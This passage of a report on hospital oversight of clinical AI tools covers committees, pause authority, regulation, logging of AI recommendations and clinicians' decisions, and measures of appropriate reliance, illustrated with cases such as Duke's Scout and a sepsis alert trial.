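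Reviews at fixed intervals won't catch everything. Ngwu recommends reassessing a tool whenever its version, its input data, the hospital's devices, the patient population or the workflow changes. This requires the vendor to tell the hospital about updates and the hospital to keep its own record of which version is running.

### Authority to pause, and independence

In some of the health systems Parker and colleagues studied, the governance group could veto a tool, while in others it only advised executives or the manager who paid for it. An advisory role may be enough when a hospital is deciding whether to buy a tool, but it is too weak once patients are at risk, because the manager who paid for the tool has a reason to wait for more data.

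A committee that meets once a month can't respond to a fault on a Saturday night, so the clinical owner and the senior clinician on duty should each have the power to suspend a tool immediately. Only the committee should have the power to restart it. This arrangement is sensible if a few days without the tool would do less harm than a few days with a faulty one.

That won't always be true. Staff may have stopped doing the checks the tool took over, or lost some of their skill at them, as may have happened in the Polish colonoscopy study. The plan for a pause therefore has to state how staff will work without the tool. If a sepsis alert starts a treatment protocol, for example, someone has to screen patients by hand while the alert is off.

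The people who chose or sell a tool should not also judge it. At Inova Health, a health system in Virginia, the leader sponsoring a tool used to complete its ethics assessment, and the vendors supplied the performance reports, according to TechTarget's *As AI tools multiply, health systems are centralizing AI management*. Even if they were honest, the leader and the vendors had reasons to want the tool to succeed. The reports were also specific to individual products, which made it hard to compare tools.

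A few rules would reduce conflicts of interest. A tool's owner can present its results but shouldn't vote on its future. The analyst shouldn't report to the tool's sponsor, and members should declare any financial ties to the vendor. The vendor can answer questions at the meeting but should then leave.

Access to data is harder to fix. Among US hospitals that use predictive AI, 80% get at least some of it from the company that supplies their electronic health record, according to Chang and colleagues. The company that sells the tool may therefore control the records needed to evaluate it. The contract should guarantee the hospital access to the stored outputs and notice of every update, and the hospital has the most power to negotiate these terms before it signs. CommonSpirit Health, a system of 150 hospitals, used its bargaining power when renegotiating a contract for an AI scribe, which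 drafts notes from conversations with patients. It dropped the vendor because the vendor couldn't meet its requirements on the use of patient data.

### One central committee or a small team for each tool

The committee behind that decision has 25 members from technology, clinical care, ethics, finance and the office responsible for the organization's mission. According to *Avoiding Missteps*, an American Hospital Association account of a panel of health executives, the committee has rejected 17 proposed uses of AI, and its dashboard tracks 260 active tools. The rejections are good evidence that the committee can keep a tool out, but they don't show that it can withdraw one that staff already use, and monitoring depends on that power.

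A central committee applies the same standard to every tool and can see their combined effect. For example, five tools may each send a nurse a manageable number of alerts but together send too many, and a team overseeing only one of the tools would not notice.

The drawback is the workload. Inova has about 70 AI features in use and is adding 12 or more a month. At that rate it would have more than 210 within a year. A committee that reviewed each of these annually and approved a dozen new ones a month would have about 30 items at every monthly meeting, which leaves four minutes for each if the meeting lasts two hours.

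Intermountain Health, which has 33 hospitals, has no separate AI committee. It wrote responsibility for AI into the charter of every existing board committee, and teams drawn from several departments evaluate, approve and introduce tools in their own areas. They aim to decide on each proposal within 30 days. These teams are likely to know the work better than a distant committee would, but a team that approves a tool and puts it into use is poorly placed to report that the tool has failed.

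Mount Sinai Health System in New York, which has more than 100 AI uses, separates testing from approval. Its AI assurance laboratory tests higher-risk tools for performance, bias and unintended harm before launch, monitors them afterwards, and makes recommendations to a central governance team. Duke Health also has a central body, called Algorithm-Based Clinical Decision Support Oversight. It was managing 52 models when Bedoya, Economou-Zavlanos and colleagues (2022) described it in *A framework for the oversight and local deployment of safe and high-quality prediction models*. Its process includes a period in shadow mode, when the model runs but clinicians don't see its output, followed by an evaluation of effectiveness before general use.

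Parker and colleagues concluded from interviews that quite different structures can be effective, but they did not compare results for patients. For judging AI's influence, it makes most sense to combine small teams with a central committee. A team of three (the clinical owner, a frontline user and an analyst) can follow each high-risk tool and report to the committee, which sets the standard, adds up the burden across tools and makes the final decision on whether a tool continues. Lower-risk tools can share a team.

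### How many hospitals monitor their tools

In the survey by Chang and colleagues, 71% of US hospitals used predictive AI linked to their electronic health record in 2024. Of these, 79% said they evaluated or monitored at least some models after launch, and 58% said they did so for all or most of them. The 58% figure probably explains why *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*, a review of hospital AI, reports that only 58.1% of hospitals monitor their AI.

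Another 18% answered "don't know", leaving only about 3% who reported no monitoring. The survey went to the person who knew most about the hospital's health IT, typically the chief information officer. If that person doesn't know whether anyone monitors the models, the hospital probably has no effective programme.

The 79% may also be too high. About half of the hospitals responded, and they were reporting on their own conduct. The published results don't separate hospitals that studied clinicians' decisions from hospitals that only checked the model's accuracy. They also cover only predictive AI, although 31.5% of hospitals had generative AI in their health records in 2024, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Half of US hospitals to adopt generative AI by end of 2025*.

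Governance seems to be spreading. Chang and colleagues found that the share of hospitals checking all or most of their models for accuracy rose from 63% in 2023 to 71% in 2024, and the share checking for bias rose from 44% to 57%. Fierce Healthcare's *AI use is common among health systems. Fleshed-out governance is not* describes a survey of health system finance leaders in which 70% had some kind of AI governance process in 2025, up from 41% a year earlier. But having a process is a minimal standard, and in the survey of 650 hospital leaders, just 22% were confident that they could produce a complete record of their AI's activity within 30 days.

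In November 2026, *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026) said that a review of 12 studies had found none that reported a formal mechanism for continuing clinician oversight after launch. The article doesn't name the review, so readers can't check how the studies were chosen or what counted as formal. Even if the count is right, hospitals may have had oversight that the papers didn't mention, so it doesn't support the article's statement that human oversight "vanishes" when software goes live.

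*Performance of predictive AI-based clinical decision support systems across clinical domains* is a systematic review of 50 studies. Only 12 involved use in live care or real time, and only four reported how often clinicians overrode alerts. A new committee will therefore find few published override rates to compare with its own.

### What the law requires and what is only advice

*Mapping AI regulation in health care with the Health & AI Policy Index* catalogued the official policies on health AI in place on 1 January 2026. It found mainly advisory documents about transparency, from more than 100 issuing bodies, and few binding rules for clinical use.

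The European Union's AI Act is the main exception. It classes many clinical AI tools as high-risk. Article 14 requires makers to design these tools so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay aware of automation bias and disregard or override their output. Article 26 covers the organizations that use the tools. *The EU AI Act* (Dennstädt, Hastings and colleagues, 2026) explains that hospitals must follow the maker's instructions, monitor the tool and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Cognizant's *Who is accountable when clinical AI gets it wrong?* (2026) notes that they must also keep the tool's automatic logs for at least six months and report serious incidents. Fines for breaking the rules on high-risk systems can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

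The word "authority" could matter a great deal, because a hospital that requires nurses to follow a protocol whenever the tool raises a flag would struggle to show that they have the authority to oversee it. However, a hospital could probably meet the monitoring duty by watching for faults, without checking whether clinicians' decisions changed.

Hospitals have longer to prepare than some guides suggest. In a paper published in June 2026, Dennstädt and colleagues say the high-risk duties become enforceable in August 2026. "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force", published in The National Law Review in July, reports that an amendment postponed them when it came into force on 27 July. The duties now become enforceable on 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists separately, such as emergency triage, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate, such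 as medical devices. The later date should therefore apply to most clinical AI tools. The extra time may be welcome, since only 26% of hospital representatives in an EU study felt ready.

In the United States, the FDA leaves hospitals to decide how to monitor their tools. Some decision-support software falls outside device regulation. The Epic Sepsis Model had no FDA clearance, and Cognizant notes that only hospitals oversaw it. *From scanner to scalpel* explains that when the FDA authorizes a tool, it can also approve a plan for future changes, so the tool may change without a new application. In September 2025, the agency asked for public comment on how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use, but the request created no obligations.

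A 2024 US regulation on discrimination in health care binds hospitals directly. It requires them to make a "reasonable effort" to identify and reduce the risk of discrimination from tools that support decisions about patient care. Hospitals may soon have less information for this work, because in December 2025 the health department proposed to stop requiring model cards, which are summaries of how an AI model works, when it certifies health-record software. A hospital that wants this information should ask for it in the contract.

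The Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, published guidance on the responsible use of AI in September 2025 with the Coalition for Health AI, an alliance of health systems and technology companies. Its recommendations include a formal governance structure, continuing quality monitoring and confidential reporting of safety events. The two organizations planned to follow the guidance with detailed playbooks and a voluntary certification. Although the guidance is also voluntary, a committee can use it to persuade executives, who tend to take an accreditor's advice seriously.

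### The cost, and what a small hospital needs

Monitoring mainly requires staff time. Parker and colleagues found that governance took substantial resources at every health system they studied, and heard that hospitals can't keep relying on volunteers to do it. If an analyst needs two days each quarter to review one high-risk tool, ten such tools would take 80 days a year, more than a third of a full-time job. The time clinicians spend reviewing cases would be additional.

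Hospitals can buy software to do some of this work. Inova and Mount Sinai use Signal 1's platform, which combines the inventory, approvals and performance monitoring. Jon McManus, Inova's chief data and AI officer, said the platform's standard sets of measures cover about 95% of what a hospital typically needs to monitor an AI application, and that adding tools took roughly six to eight weeks. Inova helped develop the platform, so its assessment isn't independent. Mount Sinai is more cautious and is testing whether the platform can match its own laboratory on four technologies. The standard measures cover performance, fairness and safety, so a hospital that bought the platform would still have to find out whether the tools change clinical decisions.

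Small hospitals have fewer staff to monitor AI tools, although they also have fewer tools to monitor. In 2024, 59% of hospitals with fewer than 100 beds used predictive AI, compared with 96% of the largest hospitals. The gap was wider between hospitals that belonged to a larger system (86%) and independent ones (37%). A hospital in a system can use the parent organization's committee, while an independent one has to set up its own or find partners.

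Some governance teams have only one to three people. Parker and colleagues report that these teams sometimes concentrated on the developer's own performance figures, IT, privacy and law, and assessed local performance through informal pilots or reviews after launch. This can leave the tool's influence on clinical decisions almost unexamined. Ngwu's essentials are a better minimum: a clear owner, documented evidence, a tested procedure for responding to the output, and someone with the authority to restrict or stop the tool. To judge influence, the hospital would also need to review a sample of cases each month, including some in which the tool gave no prompt, and have a few days of a statistician's time each year.

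Hospitals can share a statistician, contract terms, definitions of measures and the work of checking vendors' claims. They can also pool data to collect enough of it sooner. A 20-bed hospital whose tool makes 20 recommendations a month would need more than four years to collect 1,000, whereas ten such hospitals could do it together in five months. But pooled figures could hide one hospital where staff ignore every alert, so each hospital should also keep its own count of how staff respond. Each hospital also needs its own owner and frontline members, because they have to know how its staff work.

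A hospital that can't manage even this minimum should leave high-risk tools switched off. Its patients may then miss out on a tool that works, and this loss is greater when good trials elsewhere have shown a benefit. WellSpan Health, whose nine hospitals mainly serve rural areas and small communities, has gradually expanded its use of AI over five years, from one tool that supported its radiologists to 21 products. Its chief operating officer, Kasey Paulus, advises community hospitals to learn governance on low-risk tools before adopting complex ones.

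## Recording decisions and choosing process measures

A hospital can judge an AI tool's influence only if it records what the tool advised and what staff then did. Health records contain most of the decisions but little about the advice. *A global log for medical AI* (Noori, Boussina and colleagues, 2025) points out that the audit trail of an electronic health record tracks what staff do in the record, but not how they use AI models. Nobody can reconstruct this information later, so the committee has to arrange to have it recorded before a tool goes live.

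### What to log for each recommendation

*A testable framework linking diagnostic AI contribution to outcome measurement* (Kirchhoff, Berns and colleagues, 2026) proposes a minimum set of data for auditing a clinical AI tool. The framework is conceptual, nobody has yet tested it in a hospital, and two of its authors work for a company that develops diagnostic software. Its list is still a sensible place to start, and the table below adapts it by adding the decision made before the AI's advice was seen.

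| What to log | Details | What the committee can't tell without it |
|---|---|---|
| Eligible patients | Everyone the tool should cover, including patients for whom it gave no output | Whether staff missed patients because no alert appeared |
| Version | The model, alert threshold, screen layout and, for a language model, its standing instructions | Whether staff behaviour changed after an update |
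| Inputs | The data the model used, with the time of each measurement | Whether the output rested on old or missing data |
| Output | The exact score, label or text | What the clinician was responding to |
| Display | Whether the output appeared, and when, where and in what form | Whether the clinician rejected the advice or never saw it |
| Viewer | The role of the person who saw it, plus an identifier that few people can access | Whether some groups of staff respond differently |
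| Decision before | The clinician's plan, or the orders already in place, just before the display | Whether the decision changed |
| Decision after | Orders, escalations and edits, with their times | How quickly the decision changed, and in which direction |
| Override reason | A choice from a short menu, with optional free text | Where to start a case review |
| Later events | Test results, the final diagnosis and complications, within a period fixed in advance | Whether the advice and the decision were right |

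A tool can produce an output that nobody sees, so the log needs a separate entry for whether the output was displayed. Suppose a tool generates 100 alerts, but 40 go to a screen that nobody opens. Staff see the other 60 and follow 30 of them. The override rate is 50%, but a hospital that counted all 100 alerts would report 70%. It might then retrain its staff, when it should have sent the 40 unseen alerts to a different screen.

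The log should also keep the output, because running a language model again may not reproduce it. At UC San Diego Health, Noori and colleagues logged 3,766 calls to a language model that extracts answers from patients' notes for sepsis quality reports. When the model answered the same question about the same patient several times, its answers agreed 95.4% of the time on average. But when asked whether a note showed that the patient had already left hospital, it gave conflicting answers for 36.6% of patients.

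### MedLog, a proposed common log

A hospital with tools from several vendors has no standard format for these records. Noori and colleagues propose one called MedLog, modelled on syslog, the protocol that computer systems use to record events. MedLog creates a record each time a person or a program calls a model. The record has nine fields:

1. a header, with the time and an event number
2. the model and its version
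3. the user
4. the target, usually a patient
5. the inputs
6. internal artifacts, such as confidence estimates or documents that a language model retrieved
7. the output
8. outcomes, which can include clinicians' actions
9. feedback from users.

The software builds each record in stages. It sends a first message when it calls the model, and later messages with the same event number add the output, the clinician's response and what happened to the patient. A record therefore exists even if the model fails, and the hospital can add a diagnosis made days later.

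These records pile up quickly. In an intensive care unit in Bern, Switzerland, a model called BEACON recalculated each patient's risk of circulatory and respiratory failure every five minutes, which produced 223,840 records for 212 patients. With MedLog, a hospital can keep full detail during a pilot or after a major update and only a sample at other times, subject to any legal minimum for keeping logs. A committee that samples should still keep every record of advice that reached a clinician, because harmful changes in clinicians' decisions may be too rare to appear in a small sample.

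Because the Bern log included the age of each laboratory measurement, the team found a fault that staff could not have seen at the bedside. As a patient's last measurement aged from under 2 hours to over 22, the average predicted risk fell from 0.18 to 0.01, even in patients whose condition worsened within the next eight hours. BEACON was partly using a recent test as a sign that doctors were worried. A clinician could have been reassured by a low score that only reflected the lack of a recent test.

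None of MedLog's nine fields records what the clinician had decided before seeing the AI's advice, which is its main weakness for judging influence. The "user" field may also identify a scheduled program that called the model rather than the nurse who read the result. A hospital that adopts MedLog should add entries for the earlier decision, the display of the advice and the person who viewed it.

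### Three ways to capture the decision before the advice

The most direct way to measure the AI's influence is to ask the clinician for a provisional decision before the output appears. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) compared veterinary radiologists who saw the AI's findings from the start with others who first recorded a provisional reading. Recording a provisional reading did not lengthen the task. However, the radiologists who did so found the AI less useful, so this step may reduce the influence that the committee is trying to measure.

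Provisional decisions suit work in which a clinician reads one case at a time. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes German software that gave a "safety net" warning when it classified a mammogram as suspicious with high confidence. If such a warning appears only after the radiologist has marked the mammogram as normal, the system has already recorded the first decision without extra work for anyone. The method doesn't suit a sepsis alert, because the nurse may not have been thinking about that patient, and hiding the alert until the nurse answers a question could delay treatment.

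Timestamps in the health record take much less work to collect and cover every patient. If a doctor ordered antibiotics at 10:00 and the alert first appeared at 10:05, the alert didn't cause the order. This check would catch many cases like those at UC Davis, where nurses noticed problems before the chest sensor detected them. But a doctor may decide at 10:00 and type the order at 10:10, which would make the decision look like a response to the 10:05 alert. Timestamps therefore tend to exaggerate influence. They can also understate it if the doctor had already seen an earlier output, such as a rising risk score, so the order time should be compared with the time the first output was displayed. The times become less reliable if staff change when they document care to avoid negative flags, as some nurses reported in the Black Book survey.

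The third way is an exercise with a sample of past cases. Clinicians record a decision without the tool's output, see the output, and then decide again. As in the published experiments, the hospital can score the answers and safely include wrong advice, but the conditions are artificial. For live cases, Kirchhoff and colleagues suggest a related method in which a second reader judges the case without seeing the AI's output.

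Most research on reliance has used something like the exercise, but rarely with clinicians. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured whether people relied on AI appropriately. Participants made their decisions in steps in 20 of the experiments, and 20 used novices. The measures are logical, but there is little evidence on how well they work with experienced professionals.

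A reasonable plan is to use timestamps for every tool, record provisional decisions where the work already includes a first reading, and run an exercise once or twice a year for each high-risk tool. If the timestamps suggest much more influence than the exercise does, the committee should suspect that doctors are making up their minds before they enter their decisions.

### What each measure counts and what it misses

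Raees and Papangelis found no consensus on how to measure appropriate reliance, so a committee has to write down its own definitions and keep to them. The formulas below for agreement and switching follow *Knowing About Knowing* (2023), an experimental study of reliance on AI.

| Measure | Formula | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | Final decisions that match the output ÷ all decisions with an output | Includes clinicians who would have made the same decision anyway |
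| Acceptance rate | Recommendations followed ÷ recommendations shown | Treats following good and bad advice as the same |
| Override rate | Recommendations shown but not followed ÷ recommendations shown | Treats rejecting good and bad advice as the same |
| Share of decisions changed | Decisions that differ before and after the output ÷ decisions with both on record | Doesn't show whether the change was for the better |
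| Switch rate | Changes to the AI's answer ÷ cases in which the clinician and the AI first disagreed | The same, and rests on fewer cases |
| Helpful changes | Changes from wrong to right ÷ decisions with both on record | Requires the right answer, and counts minor and serious errors equally |
| Harmful changes | Changes from right to wrong ÷ decisions with both on record | The same |
| Time to action | Median time from display to the first relevant action | Leaves out patients for whom nobody acted |
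| Alerts per shift | Alerts shown to clinicians ÷ shifts those clinicians worked | An average hides the worst shifts |
| Actions per alert | Alerts followed by a relevant action within a set time ÷ alerts shown | Includes actions that would have happened anyway |

A published override rate may not measure how often clinicians rejected an AI's advice. *Enhancing Clinician Trust in AI Diagnostics* (Yu, Gomez-Cabello and colleagues, 2025) reports reducing an override rate from 87.64% to 33.29%, but the researchers calculated the overrides from old hospital records and did not observe clinicians making them. They used a formula to score each AI diagnosis and counted it as overridden if its score fell below a threshold. The rate fell as they adjusted the formula. Part of the score measured how closely the AI's diagnosis matched the one in the discharge summary, which a doctor treating the patient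 would not have had. Committees should not use this figure as a benchmark.

Software labels can mislead in the same way. In a tetanus pilot in Ho Chi Minh City, Noori and colleagues classed an alert as "handled" if the clinician interacted with it and "ignored" if not, so an alert counted as handled even if the clinician opened it and disagreed. Clinicians were more likely to ignore alerts about patients with the most severe disease, possibly because the danger was already obvious. The alerts went to a study clinician who wasn't treating the patients, so the counts provide little evidence about influence on treatment.

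Actions per alert should be compared with how often staff take the same action without an alert. In Bern, staff tested a patient's lactate, a sign of poor circulation, within four hours of 74% of BEACON's alarms for circulatory failure. They also did so after 60% of randomly chosen moments without an alarm in the same patients. The alarms were therefore associated with about 14 more tests per 100 alarms. Even those may not be due to BEACON, because, as Noori and colleagues note, doctors could have independently noticed the same deterioration that the model detected.

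In *Clinical Artificial Intelligence Agents in Nephrology*, Thongprayoon, Pesce and Cheungpasitporn (2026) recommend prioritizing time to action over the usual measures of model performance when evaluating kidney-care software. But a median time that covers only treated patients will improve if staff stop responding to the slow, difficult cases, so the committee should also report the share of all alerts that led to action within a fixed time, such as one hour. Penda Health, which runs clinics in Nairobi, tracks unresolved warnings directly through its "left in red" rate.

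Kirchhoff and colleagues recommend setting an "alert budget", the number of alerts a clinician can expect per shift, before launch. If the number later rises without a matching rise in how often clinicians act on alerts, the hospital should adjust the tool or consider withdrawing it. The budget should cover all tools together, and the committee should look at the busiest tenth of shifts as well as the average.

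### Two wards with the same acceptance rate

Acceptance can be a badly misleading measure. In an invented example, two wards each make 1,000 yes-or-no decisions with the same tool. Clinicians record a decision, see the AI's answer and then decide again. Nobody changes a decision that already matched the AI's answer.

| Before the clinician sees the advice | Decisions | Switches to the AI in ward A | Switches to the AI in ward B |
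|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician and AI both right | 740 | 0 | 0 |
| Only the clinician right | 60 | 18 | 48 |
| Only the AI right | 160 | 96 | 66 |
| Clinician and AI both wrong | 40 | 0 | 0 |

Clinicians in each ward start with 800 right answers out of 1,000, or 80.0%. Ward A gains 96 right answers and loses 18, ending with 878, or 87.8%. Ward B gains 66 and loses 48, ending with 818, or 81.8%.

The common measures don't show this difference because they are identical for both wards. Each ward initially agrees with the AI in 780 cases and switches to its recommendation in 114 of the 220 cases of disagreement, or 51.8%. Each therefore ends in agreement in 894 of 1,000 cases, or 89.4%. All the recommendations were on screen, so the acceptance rate is also 89.4% and the override rate is 10.6%.

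Schemmer and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, proposed two measures that do separate the wards. Relative AI reliance is the share of good advice that a clinician takes after starting with the wrong answer:

$$\text{Relative AI reliance} = \frac{\text{correct switches}}{\text{cases in which only the AI was right}}$$

Relative self-reliance is the share of bad advice that a clinician refuses after starting with the right answer:

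$$\text{Relative self-reliance} = \frac{\text{correct refusals}}{\text{cases in which only the clinician was right}}$$

| | Ward A | Ward B |
|---|---|---|
| Relative AI reliance | 96 ÷ 160 = 60.0% | 66 ÷ 160 = 41.3% |
| Relative self-reliance | 42 ÷ 60 = 70.0% | 12 ÷ 60 = 20.0% |

Ward A does better on both measures. The dermatologists in Küper and colleagues' study would score 10% on the first and 86% on the second, so their problem is with the first.

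Both measures leave out the 780 cases in which the clinician and the AI agreed from the start. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) explains that these cases can't show reliance, because the person may have reached the same answer alone. Including them would hide much of the difference between the wards. With them included, clinicians ended up following correct advice in 836 of 900 cases (92.9%) in ward A and 806 of 900 (89.6%) in ward B.

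The committee should report relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance separately. Schemmer and colleagues tested the effect of explanations on 200 participants. *Explain To Decide* (2023), a review of explainable AI, reports that the explanations affected relative AI reliance but had no significant effect on relative self-reliance. A combined score could have suggested that the explanations also helped people when the AI's advice was wrong.

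*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) formally distinguishes how often clinicians follow advice from how well they tell good advice from bad. Clinicians in each ward switched in 114 of the 220 disagreements. If they had chosen those 114 at random, they would have made about 83 helpful changes and 31 harmful ones, and reached 85.2%. Ward A did better than that, but Ward B did worse because its clinicians switched in 80% of the disagreements where the AI was wrong and only 41% of those where it was right. Something must be making the wrong advice more persuasive, perhaps the way the screen presents it or the kind of patient involved, and the committee should look for the cause in Ward B's 48 harmful switches.

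Ward A could also improve. Copying the AI every time would give 90.0% accuracy, and choosing the right answer whenever either the clinician or the AI had it would give 96.0%. Copying the AI is not necessarily better, though, because some errors may be more serious than others. Ward A makes 96 helpful changes and 18 harmful ones, so its changes do more harm than good if the average harmful change does more than about 5.3 times as much damage as the average helpful change prevents. For ward B, the threshold is about 1.4.

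Reviewers need to establish the right answer only for the 220 disagreements to calculate how much accuracy changed. The committee should still check some cases of agreement, because it would otherwise find none of the 40 shared errors, and people may not look further once an AI has confirmed a mistake.

Ward A's relative self-reliance is based on only 60 cases, so its 95% confidence interval is wide, at roughly 57% to 80%. A ward with 100 decisions would have only six such cases. An exercise with more wrong advice would give that ward a usable figure sooner than waiting for more data.

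### Clinician groups to report separately

Kirchhoff and colleagues recommend breaking down overrides by specialty, ward, seniority and professional role, where the hospital's rules allow it. In their example, a senior specialist overrides most alerts while a junior doctor accepts most of them. The average override rate could look healthy even if the specialist was dismissing good advice and the junior doctor was accepting bad advice. Both could also have been right, because they see different patients.

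Before a committee compares how groups of staff respond to AI advice, it should check that the groups received similar advice. In the Ho Chi Minh City pilot, the model gave a probability of at least 90% for 39.8% of its alerts at night and 14.6% during the day. If night staff in such a hospital accepted more alerts, the reason might be that they were less careful or that they received alerts with higher probabilities. Comparing day and night staff on alerts with similar probabilities would help to separate these explanations.

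Role and seniority are the most useful breakdowns to start with. Nurses often have to respond to an alert but can't order the treatment, so the committee should measure how often they escalate as well as how often treatment follows. Breakdowns by ward are useful where protocols or staffing differ. Results for small groups can identify individuals (a ward may have only one senior pharmacist, for example), so the committee should set a minimum group size, such as ten people, and combine any smaller group with others.

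### When there is nothing to accept or override

A language model may answer a doctor's question with three paragraphs about a patient's history. The doctor might use one sentence, ignore the rest and order a test that the answer never mentioned. There is no accept button to record what the doctor used, and counting how often the doctor uses the tool doesn't measure its influence on decisions.

Some of these answers contain a number, such as a dose or the probability of a disease. For those, the committee can use a measure called weight of advice, which *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes as the degree to which people shift their answer towards the AI's on a continuous scale:

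$$\text{Weight of advice} = \frac{\text{final estimate} - \text{first estimate}}{\text{AI's estimate} - \text{first estimate}}$$

Weight of advice measures how far a doctor moves from a first estimate toward the model's. If a doctor first puts the risk of a clot at 20%, the model suggests 60% and the doctor settles on 30%, the weight is 0.25, because the doctor moved 10 of the 40 percentage points between the two estimates. A weight of 0 means the doctor didn't move, and 1 means the doctor adopted the model's figure. The measure doesn't show whether the doctor was right to move, and it is undefined if the doctor and the model start with the same number.

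When the AI answers in prose, the committee can compare the clinician's plans from before and after seeing the answer. In a small random sample of uses, the software prompts the clinician to record a working diagnosis and next step before it shows the answer, and again afterwards. A reviewer who doesn't know which plan came first then judges which is better for the patient. The committee can then calculate the share of plans that changed and count the helpful and harmful changes, as it does for yes-or-no decisions. Reviewers will sometimes disagree about which plan is better, so two of them should judge at least some of the same cases.

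The committee can also track individual statements in the AI's answers. A reviewer compares a sample of answers with the patient's record, marks wrong statements and important omissions, and then checks which errors reached a signed note or an order. If reviewers find 40 wrong statements in a month's sample and clinicians corrected 30 of them before signing, the clinicians caught 75%, which is a rough equivalent of relative self-reliance. The equivalent of relative AI reliance is the share of correct and important facts, new to the clinician, that led to a suitable action. This is harder to count because someone has to find out what the clinician already knew.

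Counting edits is easier but much less informative. Software can measure how similar a signed note is to the model's draft, and Kirchhoff and colleagues accept this as one indicator of how much work the clinician did. They warn against using it to judge correctness, because a note that a doctor accepts word for word may contain an error. A small edit can also have large consequences, such as changing "no chest pain" to "chest pain". They recommend checking for changes in doses, negations and named conditions, and auditing a sample of notes.

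Agreement is particularly weak evidence when the tool has read the clinician's own words. Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) argue in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* that what clinicians tell a model can make its advice better or worse. A doctor who types "I think this is pneumonia, what antibiotic should I use?" and gets an answer that assumes pneumonia has not received an independent opinion. The log should therefore keep the question or, where privacy rules prevent this, a note of whether it contained the clinician's own diagnosis. When it did, reviewers should treat agreement as partly circular.

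### What Scout's logs could establish

Scout, a language-model tool at Duke Health in North Carolina, shows how much a hospital can learn from good logs of open-ended use, and the limits of those logs. A clinician gives Scout a task about one patient, such as summarizing an admission, and Scout searches the patient's record and answers with a citation for each claim. *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (Yeh, Gao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 80,465 tasks from 2,635 users between September 2025 and August 2026. The researchers work at the Duke institute that built and runs Scout.

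Each entry links a task to one user, one patient record, one response and one set of citations. When a user saves a task for reuse, Scout gives it an identifier and logs every later use, with its cost, response time and any feedback. Duke can therefore identify who may have received a faulty answer and retest a saved task after the model changes. A security review before the wider launch found that people outside the project needed a way to verify the logs, so Duke now sends a copy of prompts and responses to a separate system. Any committee should want the same protection when a tool's developer controls its logs.

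The logs also record what people use Scout for, which may differ from what its designers intended. Scout is not supposed to diagnose or recommend treatment, but in 14.7% of tasks users asked it to evaluate or work something out. This category includes risk assessments and recommendations as well as simple calculations. Its share was 43.4% among registered nurses, who had joined through early trials and may not be typical. Requests for summaries made up 40.4% of all tasks. A language model sorted the tasks by their wording, so the categories describe requests and not what staff did with the answers. They are still a good way for a committee to decide which answers to review first.

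The most active fifth of users accounted for 59.0% of tasks, so a committee that sampled tasks at random would mostly review that group's habits. It should instead sample users first and then sample tasks from each selected user.

Clinicians found the most instructive fault in April 2026, while testing a task for discharge summaries. The model sometimes misread descriptions of drug doses and added them up incorrectly. The results looked plausible, and only reviewers who knew the conventions of clinical notes could spot the error. Duke changed the instructions so that Scout copies medication details word for word and doesn't calculate doses. No faulty summary had reached a patient's chart. An automatic count of errors or complaints would probably have missed the fault, because users don't report errors they don't notice.

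Duke requires more evidence as more people use a saved task. One person can use a task after checking each answer. For up to about five users, the task must be tested on at least five patient cases and succeed on accuracy, completeness and relevance in more than 85% of them. For about 6 to 20 users, reviewers must evaluate at least 30 runs, including for safety. Wider use requires central approval and continuing automated checks. Matching the review to the number of users makes sense, but the early test is weak. With only five cases, a task must succeed in all of them to pass, and one that fails 40% of the time would still pass about 8% of the time. Nobody has validated the thresholds independently. By the end of the study, users had saved 752 tasks, and only two had completed approval for use across the health system.

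Yeh and colleagues say they did not establish Scout's effects on safety or the quality of care. They didn't assess patient outcomes or have a complete series of incidents. Other AI and quality projects were running at the same time, which will make it hard to attribute any later improvement to Scout. An earlier randomized trial found that Scout reduced task completion time by 37.6%, but a faster chart review can lead to the same decision.

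The most relevant evidence of influence came from a survey of 100 users, in which some said Scout had found information they had missed when they read the record. That information could have changed a patient's care. But Duke didn't link the survey to the task logs, so nobody can trace those answers to a patient, check whether the information was correct or see what the clinician did next. Asking clinicians for a one-line plan before and after 1% of tasks would have given the researchers about 800 pairs of decisions to compare.

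## Choosing outcome and balancing measures

Duke would have learned only that Scout changed what clinicians intended to do, even from 800 pairs of plans. A plan helps a patient only if staff carry it out and the treatment works. A tool's effect passes through four stages: the recommendation, the clinician's decision, the care the patient receives and the patient's outcome.

The committee can write the chain for a sepsis tool as a single sentence: the alert reaches the doctor, so the doctor orders antibiotics sooner, so the patient receives them sooner, so fewer patients die. Every "so" is an assumption that may be false. If the doctor orders antibiotics at 10:05 but the ward waits until noon for the drug, the alert has changed the doctor's decision with little effect on the patient's care.

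The committee should choose one measure for each link before launch. If it waits and then checks 20 unrelated measures, it has a 64% chance of finding at least one "significant" change at the 5% level even if the tool has no effect. To choose measures for its AI scribes, the University of California, San Francisco, started with those in published studies and aimed for a first set that was feasible or covered immediate priorities such as safety, equity and workflow, according to its *Overview of Approach*.

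### A sepsis alert measured along the chain

The SCREEN trial tested a sepsis alert on 45 wards. The alert used a simple scoring rule instead of machine learning, but it could affect care through the same steps. According to the trial's protocol, *Electronic early notification of sepsis in hospitalized ward patients*, the software ran on every ward from the start but hid its alerts. Every two months, the researchers made the alerts visible on five more wards, where the bedside nurse and a physician had to acknowledge them.

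HealthDay's *Electronic Sepsis Screening Reduces 90-Day In-Hospital Mortality* reports results for 60,055 patients in five hospitals. Within 12 hours of an alert, patients were 30% more likely to have a lactate test and more than twice as likely to have intravenous fluids ordered if staff could see the alert. The risk of dying in hospital within 90 days was 15% lower in relative terms.

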